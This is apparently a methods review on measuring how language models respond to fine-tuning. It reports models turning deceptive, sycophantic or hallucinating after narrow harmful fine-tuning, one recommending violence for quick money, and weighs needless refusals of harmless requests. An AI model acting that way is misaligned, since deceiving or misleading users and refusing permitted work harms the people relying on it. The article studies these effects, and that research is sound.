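A *person-fit* statistic can check a single fine-tuned model if the item parameters are known from other models. It measures how improbable a pattern of responses is for a model with that θ, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models that they had told to be very cautious, setting the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models. The statistic flagged 90% of runs when the instruction applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, but 35% when it applied to every request. Person-fit could therefore help detect training that worked on one part of a test, but it would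 often miss a general increase in refusals.

### When one score is enough

A test's total score can be useful even if the test doesn't measure exactly one thing. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models so similarly that averaging their scores loses little information. Separate factors can also overlap. For example, refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a combined score works best as a measurement when its parts rise and fall together. They averaged scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and tried to reproduce the resulting ranking of models from 25 items. The rank correlation with the full score was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing harmless requests raised the score.

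The reversed average measures strictness better, but hardly anyone wants a model to maximize it. Developers usually want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. A score that rewards both is a poor measure of any single tendency, but it can still be useful for making decisions if its weights reflect how much each kind of error matters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask evaluators to justify those weights.

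Some scores contain weights that nobody chose deliberately. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.88 on a test with equal numbers of each, but 0.64 if harmless requests are five times as common.

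Readers can judge whether a safety gain was worth the added refusals if the evaluation states how bad a harmful answer is relative to a needless refusal. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Model D's training is worthwhile if a harmful answer is about as bad as a needless refusal. Model E's training is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 15 times as bad. If users send 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, these thresholds rise to about 95 times as bad for Model D and 1,500 times for Model E.

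## How can a real difference between models be told from noise?

If a developer fine-tuned the same model twice with the same recipe and tested each version on fresh samples, the two gains would probably differ. So two different models can show different gains even when the training affects both equally. Before asking why one model gained more, a researcher needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

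Anyone who claims that two models responded differently to training has to test the difference between their gains. A common shortcut is to test each model's gain separately, which can be misleading. Suppose Models F and G both start at 80% safe on 200 prompts, and training brings F to 88% and G to 86%. If we treat the responses as independent, F's gain is statistically significant (p = 0.03) and G's is not (p = 0.11). These results don't show that the training worked on F but not on G. The gains differ by only two points, and the standard error of that difference is 5.2 points because it includes the noise from all four runs. If the training had the same effect on both models, a gap at least this large would appear about 70% of the time.

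### One formula for all the models

A single formula can cover every model, item and run:

logit P = θₘ − bᵢ + T(τ + uₘ + vᵢ).

This is the item-level model of Gilbert and his coauthors with one new term, uₘ. As before, T is 0 before fine-tuning and 1 after it, τ is the average effect in logits (their β₁), and vᵢ is the difference between the effect on item i and that average (their ζᵢ). The new term is the corresponding difference for language model m. If τ is 1, uₘ is 0.3 and vᵢ is −0.5, fine-tuning raises that model's log-odds on that item by 0.8.

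Statisticians call this a *mixed model*. It combines *fixed effects* such as τ, which are single unknown numbers, with *random effects* such as uₘ, which the analyst treats as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one centred on zero.

The standard deviation of uₘ, σ_u, measures how much models really differ in their response to training. If σ_u is zero, training shifts every model's log-odds equally, and differences in raw gains come only from baselines, items and noise. If the average effect τ is 1 logit and σ_u is 0.5, the effect on 95% of similar models lies between about 0 and 2 logits, so training would barely change some models and would shift others by about twice the average.

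The variance of the measured gains is roughly the variance of the true effects, σ_u², plus the variance due to noise. The four gains in Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual results (2.22, 2.23, 2.09 and 0.58 logits) have a standard deviation of 0.80. The confidence interval for the older Apertus's final failure rate implies a standard error of about 0.17 logits, so a reasonable guess for the noise in each gain is a standard deviation of about 0.2 logits. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a σ_u of about 0.77.

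Four models are too few to estimate this number precisely. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 3.0. The estimate also depends almost entirely on Apertus-v1.5. Without it, the standard deviation is 0.08, which is less than noise alone should produce, so the estimate of σ_u would be zero.

The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Six models form 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends starting with one overall test, and shows on six models that using a mixed model can change which claims about their ranking are supported. The result depended on choosing the right random effects, which the paper did not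 do in its first attempt.

The formula above also assumes that all items discriminate equally well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this assumption on their eight safety tests and rejected it for all of them, since discrimination varied about tenfold within each test. Some of that variation will end up in vᵢ unless the analyst estimates each item's discrimination separately, which takes more data.

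### Pulling extreme estimates towards the average

A mixed model also adjusts the estimate for each language model, through *partial pooling*. If g is a model's measured gain and s is its standard error, the adjusted estimate is

τ + w(g − τ), where w = σ_u²/(σ_u² + s²).

Suppose the average effect is 1 logit, σ_u is 0.4, and two models both show a gain of 2.2. The first has a standard error of 0.3, so its estimate falls to 1.77. The second is near the ceiling and has a standard error of 0.8, so its estimate falls to 1.24. The second estimate moves further toward the average because an extreme result is more likely to be due to chance when the measurement is noisy.

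With the figures above, the estimate for Apertus-v1.5 would move only from 0.58 to 0.66, so sampling noise is a poor explanation for its small gain. However, this calculation relies on a σ_u that comes mostly from Apertus-v1.5 itself. Judge error could also still explain the small gain.

Partial pooling can make estimates worse if it pulls them towards the wrong average. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated test-takers who were far stronger than the group that had supplied the item parameters. When they answered the whole test, the share of correct answers had an error of 0.054, compared with 0.094 for an item response estimate that pulled scores towards the original group's average. Similarly, pulling the θ of fine-tuned models towards the average of the starting models removes part of the gain. The formula above avoids this problem by pulling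 each gain towards the average gain.

### Separating the sources of noise

Much of the noise comes from the choice of questions and from the randomness of individual responses. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, used mixed models to separate these two sources for 22 language models on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact questions in the test, from *generalised accuracy*, performance on all questions of that kind.

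Suppose a model is safe 80% of the time on average over 200 prompts, and its safe rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error then depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Responses per prompt | Standard error for these 200 prompts | Standard error for all similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 2.2 points |
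| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 points |

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) explains that sampling more responses per prompt removes only the randomness within prompts. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises work by Keller and colleagues, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions.

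Two tests with the same average score can have quite different mixtures of noise. The 22 models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, they answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. A tester who wants to reduce noise should therefore add more questions to the table test and repeat the existing questions on the argument test. Collecting one response per prompt, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did with the models' randomness set to its minimum, can't reveal this difference.

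Using the same prompts before and after training cancels much of the variation in difficulty out of the gain, but vᵢ remains. The effect of a given prompt may also differ between models, which would require another term in the formula. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) cites an analysis of eight studies with human participants, in which ignoring a similar interaction overstated reliability by a median of 0.04 and a mean of 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1.

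Wording adds noise as well. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*, an argument about what AI test scores mean, that most tests include only one wording of each question and that the same people usually write all the questions. If a model handles that style badly, the errors all go in the same direction, and adding more questions in the same style doesn't average them out.

Judges can also make systematic errors, which collecting more responses won't remove. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) studies judges that score a series of answers, where each score can depend on the answers before it. If the answers differ enough in quality, averaging their scores over enough random orderings will rank them correctly. But simple averages can lead to wrong conclusions about groups of answers, even with unlimited data, because scores don't rise in proportion to quality.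 To make answers from before and after training comparable, a tester can have the judge score each one in a separate session. The tester can also check whether the judge's scores stay stable when its instructions change, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) does with a graded response model.

Chance also enters during training. A *random seed* fixes choices such as the order of the training examples, and a different seed produces a slightly different model. If researchers train each model only once, variation between seeds becomes part of uₘ, and no later analysis can separate the two. Suppose seeds alone change the effect of training by a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. Two models with the same average response to training will then differ by more than 0.83 logits 5% of the time, however many prompts the tester uses.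 Training a few of the models several times would let the analyst estimate the variance between seeds and subtract it from σ_u².

Many language models are related because they come from the same developer, share pretraining data or descend from the same pretrained model. If a study includes 12 models from three families of four, and effects within a family have a correlation of 0.5, it provides about as much information on the average effect as a study of five unrelated models. *AI Cartography* (2026) gives each contributor a random effect to estimate how much of the variation in models' abilities comes from their origin, after allowing for size. Analysts of fine-tuning could similarly split uₘ into a part for the family and a part for the individual model.

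*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) questions whether language models form a population that anyone can sample from, partly because the set of models keeps changing. If they don't, σ_u describes the models in the study and is only a rough guide to next year's models.

### When there are too few models

Jiang and colleagues simulated the problem directly. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used tests of language models, generated artificial responses under 18,000 conditions, and checked how well researchers could recover the truth. They compared four methods of estimation:

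- marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method for human exams
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- a neural network that estimates the parameters of models and items together

The classical methods could become too slow for large tests. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. Fine-tuning studies often include few models, and if they test each model before and after training, the abilities may form two clusters instead of a normal distribution.

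Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how reliable their item parameters were. They randomly split their 192 models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Averaged over ten random splits, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. An item that happens to separate a small set of models perfectly gets a very high discrimination estimate, which mostly disappears when the item is fitted on other models.

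With *priors*, which pull extreme parameters towards typical values much as partial pooling does, the items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. These figures are averages over items chosen for being extreme, and the priors hardly changed the other parameters. But most fine-tuning studies have far fewer than 192 models, and without priors, estimates from even half of the 192 were badly misleading about which items were best.

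A small study might do better to report plain averages than estimates of latent ability. Jo and Wilson set out the theory behind each choice. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error, so the result stands for average performance on that kind of question. Item response theory treats the score as evidence of an underlying quantity, the latent ability. In Jo and Wilson's tests of seven open models, the two approaches mostly ranked the models in the same order, but one model with equal accuracy on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on the easier one. Jo and Wilson don't consider either theory better in general. They ask evaluators to state which one they are using and, where possible, to check whether their conclusions hold under other theories.

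The case for reporting latent ability (θ) is strongest when models answer different items. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, reports a correlation of about 0.986 between θ and the average score, and justifies θ partly because it allows comparisons across different subsets of the test. That advantage disappears in a fine-tuning study where every model answers every item before and after training. A study that reports θ should include its uncertainty, for example as the probability that one model's θ is truly higher than another's, which *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) proposes.

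Small studies can also publish the result for every response, so that others can combine the data from several studies. Fitting a mixed model requires these individual results, not just overall safe rates. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such releases should be standard practice and introduces a public collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

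### Why low baselines seem to produce large gains

Even on a scale without a ceiling, measured gains tend to be larger for models with low measured baselines. For example, four models might all be exactly 80% safe before training and 90% safe after it. A tester measures each one twice before training, and chance moves the results up or down by a few points. For simplicity, the final measurement is exact.

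| Model | First baseline run | Second baseline run | After training | Gain from first run | Gain from second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 81% | 90% | 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 78% | 79% | 90% | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 82% | 79% | 90% | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 84% | 81% | 90% | 6 | 9 |

The four models are identical, but the first run alone gives a correlation of −1 between baseline and gain, which makes the training seem to work best on the least safe models. Model 1 happened to score low in its first run, which lowered its measured baseline and raised its apparent gain. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one.

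In general, let the measured baseline be t + e, where t is the true value and e is the error, and let the final measurement be t + Δ + e′, where Δ is the true gain. The measured gain is then Δ + e′ − e. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the covariance between baseline and gain is

Cov(t + e, Δ + e′ − e) = Cov(t, Δ) − Var(e).

The second term is always negative, because e appears in both quantities with opposite signs. Suppose true baselines have a standard deviation of 5 points, the error has a standard deviation of 3 points, and every model truly gains the same amount. A model that measures ten points safer than another at the start will seem to gain 2.6 points less. Converting to logits doesn't remove this effect, because the error is still in both quantities.

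Testers can avoid this problem by using one baseline sample to decide which models started low and another to calculate their gains. In the table, gains calculated from the second run are uncorrelated with the first baseline. This works only if the two samples have independent errors. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, rerunning the same prompts repeats the first sample's error, so the second sample needs different prompts.

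A mixed model can also do this by estimating the correlation between θₘ and uₘ, which shows whether models with a higher starting tendency respond more or less to training after accounting for noise. With only a handful of models, that estimate will be very uncertain.

### Two correct calculations that disagree

Comparing models that start at the same level can create a new difficulty, even though it seems to avoid the earlier ones. In 1967, the psychologist Frederic Lord imagined two statisticians studying students' weights at the beginning and end of a year at college. Neither the men nor the women gained weight on average, so one statistician concluded that the year affected both equally. The other compared men and women of the same initial weight, found that the men ended up heavier, and concluded that the effects differed. Both calculations were correct, and the disagreement is known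 as *Lord's paradox*.

The same thing can happen with fine-tuning. Suppose a group of pretrained-only models averages 0 logits before fine-tuning and 1 after, while a group of instruction-tuned models goes from an average of 2 to 3. Both groups gain 1 logit. Suppose also that in each group, models that measured one logit above their group's average before fine-tuning are only half a logit above it afterwards.

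Among models that scored 1 before training, the pretrained-only ones were above their group's average and scored 1.5 afterward, while the instruction-tuned ones were below their group's average and scored 2.5. Instruction-tuned models therefore appear to gain three times as much when models with equal baselines are compared.

If half of the variation in baselines within each group is measurement error, this pattern appears even when every model truly gains 1 logit. In that case, the models that seemed to start at the same level actually started at different levels, and the equal average gains are correct. If the baselines are precise, the models really did move closer to their group's average. One calculation then measures how much each group gained, and the other measures how models from each group compare when they start at the same level. The matching procedure that Wagenmakers and colleagues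 describe therefore needs precise baselines, ideally with a second sample to confirm that the models start at the same level.

Adjusting for the baseline statistically doesn't solve the problem either. In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett and Kanopka (2026) consider the effect of college on income when more motivated people are more likely to attend. They show that adjusting for a questionnaire score leaves part of the bias, because the score measures motivation with error. Adjusting for an item response estimate or the individual answers also leaves some bias. They instead estimate motivation, its influence on who attends and its influence on income together in one Bayesian model, so that the uncertainty about motivation carries into the result.

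### Comparing with a model that missed the training

Companies often change several things between two versions of a model. Suppose a company adds safety data to the new version of one model but not to that of another, and makes the same other changes to both. The first model goes from 60% to 80% safe, and the second from 90% to 94%. *Difference-in-differences*, a standard method in economics, uses the second model to estimate what would have happened to the first without the safety data. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the other changes would have had the same effect on both. The answer depends on what "the same effect" means:

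| What the other changes did equally to both models | First model without safety data | Effect of safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Added the same number of percentage points | 64% | 16 points |
| Raised the log-odds by the same amount | 72.3% | 7.7 points |
| Removed the same share of failures | 76% | 4 points |

In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) worked out when the choice of scale doesn't matter. Parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves order only if it holds for the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average. In practice, this requires one of three conditions: treatment was as good as random, outcomes would have stayed stable without treatment, or the population splits into two groups, with the first condition true of one and the second true of the other.

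Data can sometimes rule out this assumption. When Roth and Sant'Anna studied American minimum wages from 2007 to 2015, the assumption implied that some states had a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour. They found no clear violation in the data from 2010 to 2015, but this didn't prove that the choice of scale was harmless.

They also show that with a yes-or-no outcome, trends that are parallel when individual responses are scored 0 and 1 stay parallel under any other scoring, such as 3 and 7. This doesn't resolve the disagreement in the table, because the table rescales the safe *rates* rather than the individual scores.

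Researchers who fine-tune a downloaded model have an easier task. Without training, the model wouldn't change, so its safe rate would stay at its baseline on any scale. But a comparison of two models' gains still depends on the scale.

Athey and Imbens (2006), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences Models*, proposed *changes-in-changes*, a method that uses the models' ranks and makes assumptions that don't depend on the scale. Suppose a model started at 70%, the 30th percentile of a large comparison group, and then received safety data. If the group's 30th percentile later rises to 78%, the method estimates that the model would have reached 78% without the safety data. Any scale that keeps scores in the same order would give the same estimate.

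Changes-in-changes makes other demands instead. As Athey and Imbens explain in a later survey, *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), it assumes that the outcome without treatment is

Y = h(U, t),

where U is an unobserved quantity, t is time, and h rises with U and is the same function in both groups. The groups may differ in how U is distributed, but each group's distribution must stay the same over time. For language models, this means that any two models with the same safe rate would have reacted identically to the other changes, whatever their size or origin. *On a Debiased and Semiparametric Efficient Changes-in-Changes Estimator* (2025) describes the condition as a general, nonlinear version of parallel trends. Roth and Sant'Anna show that either assumption can hold when the other fails, so a researcher can't treat changes-in-changes as simply the safer choice.

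The method also needs many comparison models with a wide range of baselines, and it works poorly if most of them are tied near 100%. Its estimate of what would have happened doesn't depend on the scale, but the size of the effect does.

### Why one model responds more than another

Even if a large study with many seeds, prompts and judges establishes that models with low baselines respond most, the low baseline may not be the cause, because baselines are not assigned at random. A model that starts out less safe may also be smaller, have seen different pretraining data or have had less instruction tuning, and any of these could affect how it responds. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that a latent factor can easily turn out to be a proxy for model size. In Neuwinger and colleagues' study, the Apertus models also trained on more examples than the other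 two, and uₘ would absorb that difference as well.

Adding size or pretraining data to the mixed model helps only if the study contains enough models that differ in one respect but not the others. Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which they take copies of one pretrained model, randomly give each copy a different amount of earlier safety training, and then apply the same recipe to all of them. Size and pretraining would be identical, so any systematic difference in response would come from the earlier safety training. Repeating the experiment with other pretrained models would show whether the result holds more widely.

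## What happens when several models get the same fine-tuning?

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models in the same way on each of 13 datasets that make models behave worse, such as insecure code, wrong legal or medical advice, and sycophantic answers. They measured *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. In the original example, Betley and coauthors fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then recommended violence as a way to make quick money.

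Comparing models is as difficult here as it is for safety training, but this fine-tuning raises the rate of misaligned answers instead of lowering it. Headroom is therefore the distance between a model's starting rate and 100%.

### How EMERGE works

The study's benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 prompts, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: deception, sycophancy, hallucination (inventing facts), discrimination, abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each model answered every prompt ten times. Two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1 mini, scored the answers from 0 to 100, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned.

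Domingues and colleagues trained every model with the same learning rate, random seed and type of *adapter*, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. For each dataset, they removed the test prompts on the same subject as the training data, because harmful answers to those prompts would not be emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on insecure code might well write malware.

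The study also included control models, which for 12 of the 13 datasets were trained on the same prompts with good answers. On the study's scale, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (every answer misaligned), the controls averaged −0.02 and the models trained on bad answers averaged 0.23. Most of the change therefore came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The control for the insecure code dataset was secure code written for mostly different requests. Training on it raised Ministral-3-14B's score by 0.275, so the effect of insecure code on that model may come partly from training on code of any kind.

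### Does the ranking depend on the scale?

The study reports each change as a share of the headroom. Its appendix lists the starting rates and raw changes for each behaviour, so readers can try other scales. In the table below, the starting rates and raw rises are simple averages over the eight behaviours. The logits come from those averages and are approximate.

| Model | Starting rate | Share of headroom | Raw rise (points) | Rise in logit |
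|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 17.3% | 0.565 | 45.1 | 2.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.8% | 0.306 | 24.6 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3% | 0.236 | 17.3 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.0% | 0.220 | 15.9 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.4% | 0.217 | 15.3 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.6% | 0.197 | 14.9 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.1% | 0.079 | 3.6 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.2% | 0.001 | under 0.1 | 0.00 |

The models rank in the same order by raw rise and by share of headroom. In logits, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B swap places, but the middle four models are close together on every scale.

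The choice of scale matters little here because the models started at similar rates. Ministral and Qwen3-8B both started at 17.3%, but Ministral ended at about 62% and Qwen3-8B at about 35%, so Ministral changed more on any scale that preserves order. Llama went from 13.8% to 38.4%, and the next five models all started and ended within that range, so Llama changed more than they did on any such scale too. Ministral started and ended higher than Llama, so a contrived scale could make their changes equal, but no commonly used scale comes close.

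Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it changed. The 14-billion-parameter (14B) model changed most, followed by the 70B model. Within families, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B were statistically tied, while Qwen3-8B changed slightly more than Qwen3-32B. Eight models from four families are too few to rule out a moderate effect of size.

### Deception starts high

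The starting rates differ much more on deception. These prompts pressure a model to deny a fact it has been told is true, and most of the models often did so before training. The starting rates are 46% to 70% in the paper's main text, but about 40% for two Gemma models in its appendix. In the table below, the rate after training is the starting rate plus the average raw rise.

| Model | Before | After | Share of headroom | Raw rise (points) | Rise in logit |
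|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57.8% | 85.1% | 0.641 | 27.3 | 1.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 75.4% | 0.587 | 35.3 | 1.52 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.7% | 75.2% | 0.583 | 34.5 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0% | 69.7% | 0.446 | 23.7 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3% | 82.6% | 0.425 | 12.3 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 74.2% | 0.408 | 17.8 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% | 71.3% | 0.334 | 14.1 | 0.62 |
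| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.3% | 62.5% | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Ministral ranks first for change as a share of headroom but third in points and in logits. Gemma-4-31B ranks fifth by share of headroom, seventh in points and sixth in logits. A one-point rise adds 0.034 to Gemma-4-31B's share-of-headroom score but only 0.017 to Gemma-3-12B's, because Gemma-4-31B had half as much headroom.

Some of these comparisons don't depend on the scale. Gemma-3-12B started below Llama, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and ended above all three, so it changed more than they did on any scale that preserves order. It ended only about a point above Qwen3-8B, so that comparison is the least secure. Whether Gemma-3-12B changed more than Ministral depends on the scale.

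The choice of scale also affects which *behaviour* seems to change most. Averaged over the eight models, deception has the largest shift as a share of headroom, at 0.43, followed by hallucination at 0.27. In raw points, deception comes fourth with a rise of 20.7, behind anti-human sentiment at 23.2 and discrimination and abusive content at about 21 each. In logits, dangerous content also ranks above deception. Domingues and colleagues warn readers to interpret the deception figures in light of the limited headroom. Bad training data made seven of the eight models noticeably more deceptive, but the figures don't show that deception is the behaviour most sensitive to such data.

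The judges are also less reliable on deception than on most of the other behaviours. Their agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.44 for Llama and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with an average of about 0.6 for each. These estimates come from only about 22 answers per behaviour.

### Why did one model hardly change?

Qwen3.8-27B's overall rate of misaligned answers rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. A ceiling effect can't explain why the rise was so small, because the rate had room to rise by more than 86 points overall and by about 38 points on deception.

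Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapters had limited influence on this model. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the usual way a language model combines information from different parts of a text. The other 48 combine it through a different mechanism, which the adapters did not change.

Another of their results supports this explanation. Two of the datasets directly teach hallucination and sycophancy, which EMERGE measures, so the researchers could check whether each model had learned what it was taught. The table shows the shift in the taught behaviour as a share of headroom.

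| Model | Sycophancy, after training to be sycophantic | Hallucination, after training to hallucinate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.832 | 0.479 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.675 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.535 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.455 | 0.831 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.263 | 0.672 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.224 | 0.974 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.001 | 0.000 |

The two models with the least emergent misalignment also barely showed the behaviours they were taught. The test for those behaviours is rough, since it uses only 23 prompts for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy, all on subjects absent from the training data. But if a model hasn't learned to hallucinate, its good behaviour elsewhere is weak evidence that it resists emergent misalignment.

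The same training settings can therefore be a strong intervention on one model and almost none on another. Researchers could train each model until it shows the taught behaviour to the same degree before comparing how far the misbehaviour spreads. They could also repeat the training at several learning rates. If Qwen3.8-27B still behaved well after clearly learning to hallucinate, that would be much better evidence of resistance.

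### One training run and some lost answers

The study's confidence intervals are roughly ±0.005 for most models' overall scores, so Domingues and colleagues treat Qwen3-8B (0.236) and Gemma-3-12B (0.220) as different. However, the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Each model was trained once on each dataset, and variation between training seeds could easily reverse a gap of 0.016. Seed variation is much less likely to explain Ministral's lead.

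Training also made some models less coherent. The share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23 for Ministral, but by less than one for Gemma-4-31B. The misalignment rate excludes incoherent answers, so for some models it covers a much smaller share of answers after training than before. When the researchers recalculated the shifts using only items scored both before and after training, the shifts ranked in the same order. This check can't show how a model would have behaved on the items where its answers became incoherent.

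Ministral and Gemma-3-4B also lost 6.7 and 5.9 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. A model that knows less may state more falsehoods without any change in its intentions or values. But lost capability correlated at most weakly with the behaviours that depend on a correct answer (−0.27 for hallucination and closer to zero for the others), so it probably explains little of the shifts.

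### Similar totals, different changes

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a short list of questions, often the eight from the original work, and report a single rate of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues ran the eight-question test on all 104 combinations of model and dataset. Its results correlated at 0.84 with their overall score, so the test captures the size of the change fairly well, but it is much less informative about which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but an average shift of 0.31 in deception.

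The effects also vary within a behaviour. The average shift was 0.25 on sycophancy prompts about politics, but only 0.005 on prompts where the user just asks whether the model is sure of a correct answer. The published tables average the results for each type of prompt over models and omit results for individual prompts, so readers can't tell from them whether responses to the same prompts changed in every model.

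### What a different judge can change

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored existing answers from fine-tuned models under different rules. For the same answers from a model trained on legal data, the misalignment rate was 26.9% if only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42.0% if a score of exactly 30 counted too. The rates differed this much because the judge had given many of the answers exactly 30.

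They recommend weighting each possible score by the probability the judge assigns to it. If a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 20 and 40% to a score of 40, the weighted score is 28. Weighted scores rarely fall exactly on the threshold, and the legal model's rate was 32.7% under either rule. EMERGE uses the same weighting.

Weighting doesn't remove differences between judges. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of ordinary questions with answers that involve excrement. The table shows the share of coherent answers that each scoring method classed as misaligned.

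| Judge and rule | Aesthetic preferences | Excrement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, below 30 | 3.7% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, 30 or below | 9.6% | 6.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, below 30 | 8.0% | 5.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, 30 or below | 12.9% | 7.2% | 5.7 |

Aesthetic preferences did more damage under all five methods, by 0.6 to 5.7 points. With the rule fixed at "below 30", switching the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini adds 0.81 logits for one dataset and 0.52 for the other. The four middle models in EMERGE differ by less than 0.2 logits, so researchers couldn't rank such models by comparing studies that use different judges.

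Within a single study, the ranking can be more stable. EMERGE's two judges ranked all eight models in the same order. Domingues and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of thresholds for misalignment and coherence, and only the four middle models changed places. The two judges could still share a bias, and one person provided the human labels used to check them.

Training on the harmless datasets produced weighted rates of 5.9% and 4.5%, similar to the 4.0% that another study had reported after training on deliberately misaligned code. Without a harmless dataset as a control, a researcher might attribute the whole rate to malicious content.

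### Do larger models gain less from safety training?

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to make five reasoning models safer. These were smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The training set had only 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with example reasoning about a safety policy and a suitable answer. The researchers scored each model by the percentage of its answers that the classifier Llama Guard judged safe, averaged over four tests.

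Their claim is that larger models show a diminishing return. The table gives the results for the three smallest.

| Starting model | Safe rate before | Safe rate after | Raw gain (points) | Fall in failures | Rise in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.5 | 85% | 2.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 47.9 | 88% | 2.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 38.9 | 88% | 2.63 |

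The raw gain was smaller for larger models, but fine-tuning removed a slightly larger share of their failures, and the two Qwen models gained the same amount in logits. The average gain across all five models was 40 points, so the 14B and 32B models must have averaged about 29. The 14B model started at 64.5% safe, where a rise of 2.8 logits would add about 32 points. We would expect a smaller raw gain from a higher baseline even if size made no difference.

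The effect of model size varies by test. On WildJailbreak, which has 250 disguised requests, the 1.5B and 8B models both started at 53.2% safe. The 1.5B model ended at 84.8% and the 8B model at 92.8%, so the larger model gained more on every scale. On WildChat, which has 370 requests, the 8B model started highest (68.4%) and ended lowest (86.8%), so it gained less than the other two on every scale. But it finished 0.2 points behind the 1.5B model, a difference of less than one prompt.

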